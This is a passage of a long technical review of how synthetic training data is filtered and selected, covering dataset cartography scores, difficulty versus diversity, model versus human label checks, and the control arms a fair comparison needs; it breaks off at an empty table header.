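Many filters use scores from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. A model usually goes through its training data several times. After each pass e, they recorded p(e), the probability the model gave to an example's recorded label. The example's confidence is the average over all E passes,

confidence = (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(E)) / E,

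and its variability is the standard deviation of the same numbers. If the probabilities over five passes are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the confidence is 0.56 and the variability 0.27. Swayamdipta's team called examples with high variability ambiguous. Those with low variability were easy if confidence was high and hard if it was low.

They then trained RoBERTa on a third of each of four human-written datasets. WinoGrande contains puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, SNLI and MultiNLI contain inference examples, and QNLI contains questions paired with sentences that may or may not answer them. The table shows percent accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

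| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 86.0 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 85.6 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| Hardest third | 87.2 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 83.9 |

The ambiguous third beat the random third by two to almost six points and also beat the full dataset. On WinoGrande, the highest-confidence third scored 83.9%, below the random third.

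When the team trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, the model did no better than chance, although random subsets of similar size still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples was enough to make training succeed. Hard examples were often mislabelled. The team trained a simple program to detect mislabelled examples from the model's low confidence on them, then relabelled 50 flagged examples each from WinoGrande and SNLI. Of these, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label.

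These experiments used human-written data with mostly sound labels. WANLI applied the same idea to synthetic data but did not compare the filtered data with a random subset, so it is unknown how much the filtering contributed to the results.

Selecting difficult examples has not reliably helped larger models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on subsets of three multiple-choice question sets. They selected the subsets by low confidence, high variability or one of three other difficulty scores. Random subsets often did as well or better, although high variability was among the best choices for one of the question sets.

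Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage, meaning how well a subset represents the kinds of example in the whole set. They sorted the examples into clusters and measured how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from that of the whole set. Random subsets always differed least, and accuracy tended to be lower for subsets that differed more (rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). However, the test questions came from the same sources as the training questions, so these results don't show that random selection is best under distribution shift.

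*ICLHerd* (2026) also reports that random selection is hard to beat, but some methods have beaten it. The method proposed in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) did so at all five subset sizes tested, from 3,000 to 25,000 examples out of a pool of 52,000. Filters based on a language model's judgment beat random filtering in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

### The same scores on synthetic text

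Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tested the cartography scores on text generated by the language models Llama, Olmo, Qwen and Gemma. The tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, identifying emotions in tweets, labelling each word's part of speech, and parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). For each task and generator, they trained RoBERTa on a random third of the synthetic examples and on thirds selected by confidence, variability or correctness. Correctness is how often the model's preferred answer matches the recorded label during training.

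The next table shows the number of generators for which a selected third of the data beat the random third. It includes fewer generators for the grammar tasks because some produced badly formatted output for them.

| Task | Highest confidence, in-distribution | Highest confidence, out-of-distribution | Highest correctness, in-distribution | Highest correctness, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
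| Sentiment | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Emotions | 3 of 4 | not tested | 3 of 4 | not tested |
| Parts of speech | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Parsing | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Selecting for high correctness was the more dependable choice, but it did worse than random selection in four of the nine out-of-distribution comparisons. For parts of speech, it made a large difference only with Olmo's data, where out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.5% with the random subset to 80.1%. With Qwen's and Gemma's data, the two subsets were within 0.1 points of each other. The parsing results mean little because even the best synthetic data produced a model that scored under 30%, compared with over 90% for human data.

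The sentiment task shows how much can go wrong. These are the accuracies on Yelp reviews, in percent:

| Subset of synthetic reviews | Llama | Olmo | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.6 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Highest confidence | 20.0 | 31.6 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Highest correctness | 41.5 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 47.6 |
| Lowest confidence | 35.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 49.8 |
| Lowest correctness | 20.0 | 28.9 | 37.3 | 48.0 |

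Guessing among five ratings would score about 20%, so several of these models had learned nothing useful. One of them was trained on the random subset of Olmo's reviews, so every other subset of Olmo's reviews looks good by comparison. Lago and colleagues report one score per subset and no measure of spread, so some of the failures could be due to unlucky training runs.

Even so, choosing the highest-confidence reviews lowered scores by between 17 and 23 points with three of the four generators. Scores did not fall with human-written reviews, where the highest-confidence third scored 57.3% and a random third 56.6%. One possible reason is that the highest-confidence synthetic reviews were nearly all very positive or very negative, leaving few examples of the middle ratings. The study does not report the ratings in each subset, which would test this.

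Choosing the most ambiguous synthetic reviews did not reliably beat random selection either. On Yelp, these high-variability subsets did worse than random ones with reviews generated by Qwen and Gemma, but better with Olmo's.

### A filter that preferred typical pictures

Liu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with synthetic images. One of the filters they tested used CLIP to score how well each image matched its class name, then kept the highest-scoring images. This filter did much worse than random selection. When they fine-tuned two networks on a million selected images each and tested them on ImageNet, the networks reached accuracies of 62.6% and 72.4% with the CLIP-selected images, compared with 71.9% and 78.5% with randomly selected ones.

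The pictures CLIP scored highest were closer to the typical real images of each class than to the unusual ones. Image generators already produce too many typical pictures, so filtering by CLIP score made the imbalance worse. The researchers' own filter gave higher scores to pictures that resembled real ones but differed from the most typical examples. It reached 73.1% and 79.0%, a small gain over random selection. They also report that models trained on its selections did best on all their out-of-distribution tests, which included sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs.

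The best balance between resemblance to real pictures and variety depended on the generator. With the weakest of three generators, choosing pictures that closely resembled real ones worked better. With the strongest, variety became more important as the subset grew. This broadly fits the theory that easy examples are best when a generator is poor and hard examples are best when it is good.

### Hard and varied mathematics problems

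In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) studied difficulty and variety separately. A language model wrote 300,000 new mathematics problems by modifying existing ones, and a smaller "student" model tried each problem 16 times. They discarded problems that the student solved in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its attempts. This left about 150,000 problems, each paired with one solution by the student that reached the intended answer.

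They drew training sets from this pool in four ways, keeping the sets equal in size at each scale from 4,096 to 32,768 problems. One method favoured "quality", which in this study means difficulty, measured by how rarely the student solved a problem. Another maximised the number of different mathematical skills in the set, a third combined the two aims, and a random draw served as the baseline. They then fine-tuned the student on each set.

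Selecting for quality improved results on MATH, the in-distribution test, but selecting for diversity alone did not. At the largest size, a training set with an average quality of 0.8 beat one with an average of 0.2 by more than 2.5 percentage points. The method that combined quality and diversity beat random selection by up to three points and reached 45.5%.

On AIME, the out-of-distribution test, diversity mattered more. The model trained on the diverse set solved 25% of the problems, compared with 19% for the random set. This is the clearest case of selection for variety improving out-of-distribution results on synthetic data, but a problem counted as solved if any of 96 attempts was right. The diverse set had no clear advantage until the models had at least 16 attempts, so someone who uses only a model's first answer might see no benefit. An AIME paper has 15 questions, so the six-point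 gain is about one extra question per paper, and the researchers don't describe repeating the random draw or the training.

The random baseline was stronger than a random sample of the raw output would have been, because the first filter had already removed problems that were trivial or that the student never solved. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further filtering, not the effect of the first filter.

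Harder problems were more likely to be faulty. One task was to find a quadratic polynomial with −2i as a root and a constant term of 5. The generated solution found x² + 4, added 5, and gave x² + 9, whose constant term is 9. The student reached the same wrong answer in two of its 16 attempts, so the problem passed the screening. A careful inspector would reject it. Yet training sets with more hard problems gave better results on MATH despite containing more such errors. An inspector might improve results further by removing only the faulty problems, but Havrilla and colleagues did not vary validity while holding difficulty constant.

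Building diversity into the generation process also failed to help. A method that kept modifying varied, difficult problems produced final training data covering about 3,000 combinations of skills, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method. But the resulting model scored 44% on MATH, three points lower than the simplest method's model, and also did worse on AIME. The method may have used faulty problems that looked difficult as starting points for more faulty problems. The simplest method also yielded more usable training examples, so the training sets differed in size.

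### Removing invalid examples by machine

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter meant to remove examples with the wrong label. This is closer to what inspectors usually do than ranking examples by difficulty or resemblance, as the filters so far mostly did. It made counterfactual examples by hiding the words that mattered most to a classifier and having a language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. The filter then dropped any example that the classifier did not assign to the intended label.

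Filtering raised the share of edits that a second classifier labeled valid from 76% to 86% for film reviews and from 75% to 96% for language inference. These figures may overstate the improvement, since two classifiers can agree more easily on obvious texts than on equally valid subtle ones. The table shows percent accuracy on film reviews from other collections and on product and business reviews, averaged over five seeds.

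| Training data | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 76.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| With all edits | 76.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| With the edits that passed the filter | 76.8 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| With a small set of edits that passed | 77.7 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 89.8 |

Filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four tests by 1.1 to 1.3 points, and each loss is more than twice its standard error across seeds. For language inference, the large rise in measured validity did not improve results on any of the four out-of-distribution tests.

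Adding all the edits doubled the training data, while adding only the filtered edits increased it by 85%. Testing a random sample of the unfiltered edits, equal in size to the filtered set, would have shown whether the filter or the smaller set caused the losses. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the small set in the last row increased the data by only 4% and gave the best results. But Treviso and colleagues did not test an unfiltered set that small, so the last row doesn't show that filtering caused the gain.

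### Choosing what the generator sees

In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) compared random and deliberate ways of choosing the examples in a language model's prompt. They then trained classifiers on the model's unfiltered output, so the study is only indirect evidence about selecting from data that has already been generated.

The study compared eight selection strategies with random choice and with a prompt that contained no examples. Eight datasets, three generators and three draws of starting examples gave 72 cases. On in-distribution tests, random choice gave the best classifier in 16 of the 72 cases, more than any other strategy. A cartography strategy that mixed easy and ambiguous examples came next, with 11.

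On out-of-distribution tests, the most successful strategy was to have the model write some texts first and then use the least similar of them as examples. This strategy was best in 23 cases, and random choice was best in eight. But its improvement over the better of the two baselines was statistically significant in only six of the 23, and its average gain across all cases was small or absent for most datasets.

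The dissimilarity strategy worked best on MultiNLI, so Cegin and colleagues examined 100 of the texts generated for that dataset. They saw no difference between texts from the dissimilarity strategy and those from random choice, and the counts of distinct three-word sequences were almost the same (4,480 and 4,430). If the gain was real, reading the texts did not reveal its source, so an inspector could not have selected for it.

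### The risk of keeping only clear cases

An inspector who keeps only examples with an obvious label may end up with a set much like the high-confidence subsets. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their model's scores on a set of SNLI examples with the labels five people had given each one. People agreed most on the examples the model was confident about and often disagreed on those it was unsure of. INSPECTOR's participants tended to mark only texts they were sure of, so they could have been selecting high-confidence examples without intending to.

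The results for synthetic sentiment reviews and for CLIP's choice of pictures support this concern. They don't support favouring examples that seem ambiguous, because high-variability reviews gave inconsistent results and low-confidence examples often have wrong labels. Selecting for high correctness did better than selecting for high confidence, possibly because correctness depends on whether the model's preferred answer matches the label and not on how sure the model is, so a borderline review can qualify. The equivalent instruction to an inspector would be to reject an example when its label is wrong, not merely when the label is hard to decide.

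People are also usually less strict than these filters, which often kept a third of the pool or less. Suppose that 20% of a pool is unusual but correctly labelled, and an inspector rejects half of those examples and nothing else. The unusual share falls to about 11%. A filter that kept only the most typical third would remove all the unusual examples. The harm that automatic filters can do is therefore closer to a worst case for human inspection than to its usual effect.

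## Would a model's check do as well as a person's?

Most automatic filters rank examples by a score. A current language model can do something closer to human inspection, checking whether an example's label fits and giving a reason. Eight of the 15 INSPECTOR participants already used a model's predictions to decide what to keep.

Searches found no 2026 study that has people and a current model select from the same pool of synthetic data, then trains a classifier on each selection. The closest experiments either measure the harm from unchecked data or compare model labels with human labels on real text.

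### How much harm is there to prevent?

Checking synthetic data can at most prevent the damage that the unchecked data would do. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to rely on the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) looked at whether synthetic data makes this worse. They expected that it would, because a generator trained on MultiNLI might exaggerate the shortcut.

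Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one copy of the language model Llama-2-7B to classify MultiNLI examples and another to write new ones. The second copy wrote about 1.8 million examples, which nobody checked. Zhang and Pavlick drew random sets of 18,020, 36,040 and 73,080 of these and trained the classifier further on each set. For comparison, they also trained it on the same numbers of original MultiNLI examples. They repeated the experiment with six versions of the classifier, whose earlier training ranged from no MultiNLI examples to all 391,722.

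Only the classifier that had started with 20,000 examples clearly showed the expected pattern of accuracy rising on MultiNLI and falling on HANS. In most settings, original data helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than synthetic data did. The gap was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had expected, and they concluded that the results did not fully support their hypothesis.

Their word counts suggest why. Examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise were about twice as common in the synthetic data, but the share of them labelled as following from the premise was nearly the same, at 90% in MultiNLI and 92% in the synthetic data. A model becomes more likely to learn the shortcut only if that share rises.

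Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set from the same pool. Every example labelled as following from its premise had complete word overlap, and no other example did. Accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This harm doesn't require any wrong labels, so a person or a model reading the biased set one example at a time could approve all of it. A program that counted overlapping words for each label would detect the problem.

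Generated data can also improve robustness. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three commercial language models on 10,000 human-labelled SNLI examples, then repeated the training with 1,500 of them replaced by generated ones. The simple generated examples had one-sentence premises, while the complex ones had four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise. The table shows average percentage accuracy over five training runs on six hard and five easier out-of-distribution tests.

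| Model and tests | Human-labelled only | With simple generated examples | With complex generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, hard | 59.62 | 58.81 | 60.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, easier | 79.63 | 83.29 | 82.24 |
| Command R, hard | 59.48 | 56.45 | 58.24 |
| Command R, easier | 82.51 | 83.64 | 83.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hard | 65.90 | 64.40 | 68.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, easier | 81.38 | 83.63 | 83.53 |

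Swapping in generated examples raised scores on the easier tests in every case. On the hard tests, simple examples lowered scores by up to three points, while complex ones raised them for two of the three models. Fine-tuning on human-labelled data alone lowered scores more than any of these swaps did. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.75% on the hard tests and Gemini scored 76.85%.

These generated examples had passed a model's check. GPT-4o-mini labelled each of its own examples eight times, and the team discarded any example whose labels differed. In a rare comparison, the team also trained GPT-4o-mini on the same number of unchecked examples. With complex examples, the check raised average accuracy on the hard tests from 58.61% to 60.87% and made little difference on the easier ones. The whole gain came from two of the six hard tests, including an 11-point rise on a test of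 implied meanings. Average accuracy on the other four fell slightly. With a simpler set of generated examples, the check had almost no effect on the hard or easier tests.

### Training on model labels and human labels

Auditors check whether passages in a company's accounts satisfy the International Financial Reporting Standards. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, paired rules from these standards with passages from real company reports. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 20,000 pairs. All three agreed on 11,161, and junior accounting analysts labelled nearly all the rest.

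The team then trained search models to find the passages relevant to a given rule. Some learned from 4,930 pairs that the language models had agreed on, and others from 1,616 pairs that people had labelled. The table shows the percentage of rules for which a relevant passage appeared in the top five or top 15 results. TSDAE and SimCSE are two ways of preparing the search model before this training.

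| Search model and labels | Seen rules, top 5 | Seen rules, top 15 | Unseen rules, top 5 | Unseen rules, top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSDAE, human labels | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.0 | 36.0 |
| TSDAE, model labels | 4.7 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 40.0 |
| SimCSE, human labels | 7.8 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| SimCSE, model labels | 5.7 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 48.0 |

Human labels did better on rules that had appeared in training, and model labels did better on unseen rules in three of the four comparisons. There were 25 unseen rules, so the largest gap, 48% against 32%, is a difference of only four rules. The 95% confidence intervals for human and model labels overlap.

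The experiment can't show whether people or models judged better, because the model-labelled set was three times as large as the human-labelled one. The sets also differed in difficulty, since people labelled only the pairs on which the models had disagreed. Training on a random 1,616 of the model-labelled pairs would have made the sets equal in size but not in difficulty.

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) came closer to a fair comparison in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, because people and a model labelled examples from the same pool. The researchers trained BERT on one of three hate-speech datasets and adapted it to another, which gave six combinations. In each combination, the second dataset supplied a pool of 2,671 to 5,000 real posts. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

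| How the classifier adapted to the new dataset | Average score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.672 |
| Trained on its own labels | 0.647 |
| Trained on Llama 3's confident labels | 0.861 |
| Trained on model labels plus 2,000 human labels, best version for each combination | 0.914 |

Adding 200 to 800 human labels was enough to beat the best result achieved without any. In most of the six combinations, 2,000 human labels alone did not match that result.

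The human labels had an advantage that inspection of synthetic data may not have. The three datasets define hate speech differently, and the purchased labels came from the same new dataset as the test labels. The purchased labels could therefore help the classifier learn the test's definition, as well as correct Llama's mistakes.

When people and models disagree, it isn't always clear who is right. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) examines labels for habits of biased thinking, such as treating one failed interview as proof of never getting a job. GPT-4 labelled each text five times, and the team kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. Three psychology experts then compared GPT-4's labels with the original human ones on 101 texts where the two differed, without knowing which were which. Each expert chose GPT-4's labels about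 as often as the human ones. The experts also agreed little with one another, with an agreement score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than those trained on the human labels. But the team tested each classifier on the same kind of label it was trained on, and consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right. For example, if a program assigned labels by text length, a classifier could score well at predicting them even though the labels were useless.

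### Errors that models share

The best argument for human checkers is that a model may make the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same wrong answer. This inflates scores most for models from the judge's own provider or family. In the hate-speech experiment, the classifier trained on its own labels got worse.

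GPT-4o-mini's check of its own examples helped on some tests. Asking a model the same question eight times can expose errors it makes only occasionally, but not errors it makes every time.

Using several models may not solve the problem either. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 46 of 500 Bengali social media posts as hateful. Claude marked 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. If a developer removed the posts whose labels differed from one model's, at most 26 of the 46 hateful posts would remain, and perhaps fewer than ten, along with nearly all the harmless ones. A majority vote would have the same bias, because all four models marked fewer posts as hateful than people did.

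In the accounting study, human labels helped correct a bias of this kind. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of the disputed pairs. A majority vote of the three models matched the human label on only 64% of these pairs, while always answering "not applicable" would have matched on 74%. A classifier that learned from human labels when to trust each model reached 82%. This is evidence that human knowledge added something, although any two analysts agreed on average only 66% of the time on a sample of the disputed pairs.

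People can also notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a wrong setting that cut generated Turkish answers down to a few words. One of the three models that judged the resulting items appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. Ballı found the fault only by reading the generated text, and correcting the setting made the gap disappear.

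Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each generation condition before calculating any statistics. If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty item among 20 is

1 − (1 − f)²⁰.

A random sample of 20 items has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty item if one in ten is faulty, and a 33% chance if one in 50 is. Such a spot check can reveal a broken process in a few minutes, but it doesn't select training examples. For edits made by a fixed rule, even the spot check may be unnecessary. In Ballı's test, a program that compared each edited sentence with its original found all 20 failed edits among 50.

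### Accuracy, consistency and cost

Model checks remove many bad examples. In *PADMÉ* (2026), the labels of 110 out of 150 synthetic pairs matched the majority judgment of human reviewers. The first model filter kept 96 of these correctly labelled pairs (87%) and 18 of the 40 wrongly labelled ones (45%), which raised label accuracy from 73% to 84%. An inspector who accepted 90% of the correct pairs and 30% of the wrong ones would have raised it to about 89%.

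In *DKL* (2026), a Llama model rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those rated 10. It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed, but it also cut the two datasets by 26% and 32%. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two human annotators each accepted at least 88% of what a model filter had kept, and the filter was generally stricter than they were.

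Models are often more consistent than people. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 91% of decisions to keep or reject 100 generated records of AI agents at work. Filtering kept about 65% of the full set. If each model accepted about that share of the sample, their agreement was roughly 0.8 on the scale where 0 is chance. The accounting analysts scored 0.39 on the same scale and the psychology experts 0.20. However, the people judged disputed cases, while the models judged a random sample. The models may also have agreed partly because they made the same errors.

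The result also depends on which model or person does the checking. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell synthetic table records from real ones. Two trained annotators scored 66% on average, but their scores differed from each other by about 21 points on average. A small Llama model scored about zero, and Gemini matched or beat the annotators.

The clearest advantage of models is cost. Akasukpe and colleagues estimate that labels from all three of their models cost at least $3 per 1,000 pairs, while WANLI's two reviewers cost about $240 per 1,000 examples. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough that a developer with a big pool might have models check everything and pay people to review only part of it. Which part people should review is less clear. In the hate-speech experiment, how posts were chosen for human labelling mattered less than whether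 the classifier also learned from model labels, though choosing posts that Llama was unsure about reduced the number of human labels needed in some cases.

### Adding human-written examples instead

People could also spend their time writing new examples. Ashok and May found that replacing up to 90% of a human-made training set with synthetic examples usually did little harm on ordinary tests, but replacing the last 10% did much more harm. Including 125 human-made examples among 5,000 raised the score on ROPES, a set of questions about applying a passage to a new situation, by 8 to 12 points out of 100 in three runs.

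Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human-made ones. The average was about 1,200 for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 17,700 for WANLI. By that estimate, a human-made example for WANLI is worth buying if it costs less than about 88 synthetic ones. For questions about fairy tales, the estimate was 282,000, which they warn against taking literally because it comes from extending a fitted curve.

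These results come from adding human data rather than checking synthetic data. Reviewing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples would change the training set much less. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, the reviewer would correct about 25, or 0.5% of the set. The 125 human-made examples also came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the model trained on the kind of question it was tested on.

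WANLI is a partial exception, because people mostly reviewed its examples rather than writing them. But the reviewed and unreviewed examples also differed in their generators and prompts, and only the reviewed ones came from the same dataset as the test examples.

Under distribution shift, raising the human-made share of the training set from zero to a quarter increased accuracy by 0.5 to 2.9 points. Each further quarter added about as much on average, so a small human-made share did not have the same outsized effect.

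## What controls does a fair comparison need?

An inspected set can beat a random one for reasons that have little to do with human judgment. It may contain more examples or happen to have a more useful mix of alterations, the training run may have had a lucky seed, or a program could have picked an equally good set. An experimenter can test each explanation by adding an arm, a training condition that differs from the inspected one in a known way.

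Suppose several people each inspect the same pool of altered texts, as in the INSPECTOR study. For the texts each person keeps, the experimenter builds the comparison sets below. Every arm uses the same starting model, original data and number of training steps.

| Arm | How to build it | What the inspected set rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Draw as many examples from the pool as the inspector kept | The gain came from having more data |
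| Matched random subset | Draw the same number from each class and kind of alteration as the inspector kept | The gain came from the mix of classes and alterations |
| Random subset with corrected labels | Draw at random, then have independent annotators fix the labels | Correct labels alone explain the gain |
| Automatically filtered subset | Let a program choose the same number | Software could have done the selecting |
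| Rejected examples | Take an equal number that the inspector read and turned down | The inspector's decisions had nothing to do with usefulness |
| Whole pool | Use everything | Discarding examples cost more than it gained |

Suitable controls would show how much of a gain comes from human inspection itself. For example, if attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.50 against models trained on random subsets and 0.34 against models trained on inspected subsets, inspection would appear to lower the rate by 0.16. But if the rate were 0.44 for random subsets with the same mix of classes and alterations as the inspected ones, that mix would account for 0.06 of the reduction. If it were 0.36 for subsets chosen by an automated filter, human inspection would lower the rate by only 0.02 more than the filter.

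The random-sampling arm needs many samples, each the same size as the set one inspector kept. Kang and colleagues used one sample of average size per task, while Huang and colleagues drew the equal-size control for their human-edited examples five times.

### Matching the kinds of alteration

Inspectors who accept whole groups change the mix of alterations, and the effect of a given alteration depends on the test. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models on six datasets. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two datasets of simple objects but lowered accuracy on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt performance on three others. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an alteration helps when it imitates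 a way the data really vary, and otherwise may waste some of the model's capacity.

A fair comparison needs a random subset that matches the inspected set in its mix of texts, for example in how many contain typing errors. Otherwise, a difference in the mix alone could make an inspector look skilled on a misspelling attack or unskilled on reviews from another website.

Exact matching is hard in a small pool. INSPECTOR's 20 alterations and two classes make 40 combinations, with about 15 film-review texts in each. Broader groups would help, but the five categories that Kang and colleagues list are unsuitable because they group word deletion with typing errors, which rarely change a review's meaning. If an inspector accepts every text in a group, the matched draw for that group will contain the same texts. A larger pool reduces the overlap.

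Comparing against the matched random subset also leaves out a benefit for which inspectors may deserve credit. Noticing that word deletion ruins reviews is a useful judgment, but a developer could then apply it as a rule without reading further examples. The experiment should therefore report results against both the matched and the unmatched random subsets.

### Why rejected examples are not a random control

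Comparing the kept examples with the rejected ones exaggerates the benefit of inspection over random sampling, though the rejected examples are a convenient control because inspection produces them without extra work.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, used a control matched in size and source when they trained a four-billion-parameter language model to repair software. Each training task includes a bug description and tests that determine whether the model's repair earns a reward. A language model acting as judge examined 17,861 tasks and kept 7,500, after rewriting the descriptions of 1,233 of them. The control was another 7,500 tasks from the same three sources in the same proportions, nearly all of which the judge had rejected. The model trained on the kept tasks scored higher on a separate set of real bugs than the model trained on the control tasks at all five points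 in training where the team compared them.

This is evidence that the kept tasks were better than the rejected ones, although the rewriting may have contributed. A random subset would have contained both kinds. If a model's score rises in proportion to the share of kept tasks in its training set, then

gap between kept and random = (1 − a) × gap between kept and rejected,

where a is the share of the pool that the judge kept. Here a is 0.42, so the advantage over a random subset would be about 58% of the advantage over rejected tasks. For an inspector who keeps 90% of a pool, it would be only 10%. The exaggeration is therefore greatest when the inspector rejects little.

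The control in *Arctic-SWE* also had a flaw that shrank the measured gap rather than widening it. One source, R2E-Gym, had only 1,429 rejected tasks for 2,086 places, so the team filled the remaining 657 with tasks the judge had kept, in their original descriptions. These made up almost a third of the R2E-Gym control and 9% of the whole control. By the same proportional reasoning, the measured gap was about 91% of what a control made only of rejected tasks would have shown. The measured gap would still overstate the advantage over random selection, because a random draw of 2,086 R2E-Gym tasks would have contained about 1,240 kept ones.

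In a study with human inspectors, the rejected arm must contain only examples that somebody read and rejected. INSPECTOR's participants may not have read many of the texts they left unmarked. Treating those texts as rejected would mix sound examples into that arm.

### Separating correction from selection

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how to measure the value of better labels without changing the training examples. The judge had found thousands of tasks whose tests gave full reward to a wrong repair. The team strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks, then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the model with stronger tests scored 59.1%, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Both models trained on the same tasks, so selection cannot explain the difference. The difference is also larger than the spread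 of about two points between runs of the same recipe, although most of the paper's comparisons use a single seed.

For text classification, the equivalent is a random subset with its labels corrected. If it performs as well as the inspected set, the choice of texts added nothing beyond correct labels. If it performs better, inspectors may be discarding useful texts that only needed a new label. Annotators who don't know what the inspectors chose could label the whole pool once, which for INSPECTOR means 1,376 texts across the two tasks. The experimenter could then correct any number of random subsets without more annotation. Some texts will be too garbled to have a correct label, but the experimenter can replace them with other randomly chosen texts.

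### The filter and the whole pool

The automatically filtered arm should use the same information the inspectors saw, which for INSPECTOR was the language model's predictions and the quality scores. A version of this arm with a current language model would show whether human inspection still adds anything to automatic filtering.

An experiment with an automatic filter shows why a model trained on the whole pool can't replace the random arm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek. They scored 62,562 mostly synthetic examples for how well each showed its reasoning, and kept the top quarter. A model trained on that quarter scored 69.5%, the same as one trained on the whole pool, while a model trained on a random quarter scored 69.0%. Most of the examples were probably redundant, and almost any quarter would have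 worked about as well. Without the random quarter, the filter would have seemed to find the useful part of the data.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selection had no effect, but their scores appear to come from one training run each. Elsewhere in the same project, they found that scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If that applies here, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about six points, so comparing single runs could miss a real benefit of several points or show one that doesn't exist.

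### How much results vary by luck

Four things vary by chance in this experiment: which people inspect the pool, which examples a random draw contains, which seed the training run uses, and which texts the test includes.

Changing the random seed can greatly change a model's robustness while barely changing its ordinary accuracy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on the same MultiNLI examples, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI questions, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS questions where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Some of the widest differences were on very simple questions, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited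 the doctor", where one model got none right and another got 66%.

Recent work also finds large differences between seeds, as earlier work did with BERT. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found significant variation in both overall scores and individual predictions on two standard collections of language tasks. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten runs of RoBERTa on each of several datasets, including one run that correctly identified no positive examples. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) gives the spread for a four-billion-parameter model on tests in five subjects. The table compares these results with those of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who used a 35-billion-parameter model.

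| Source | Test | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
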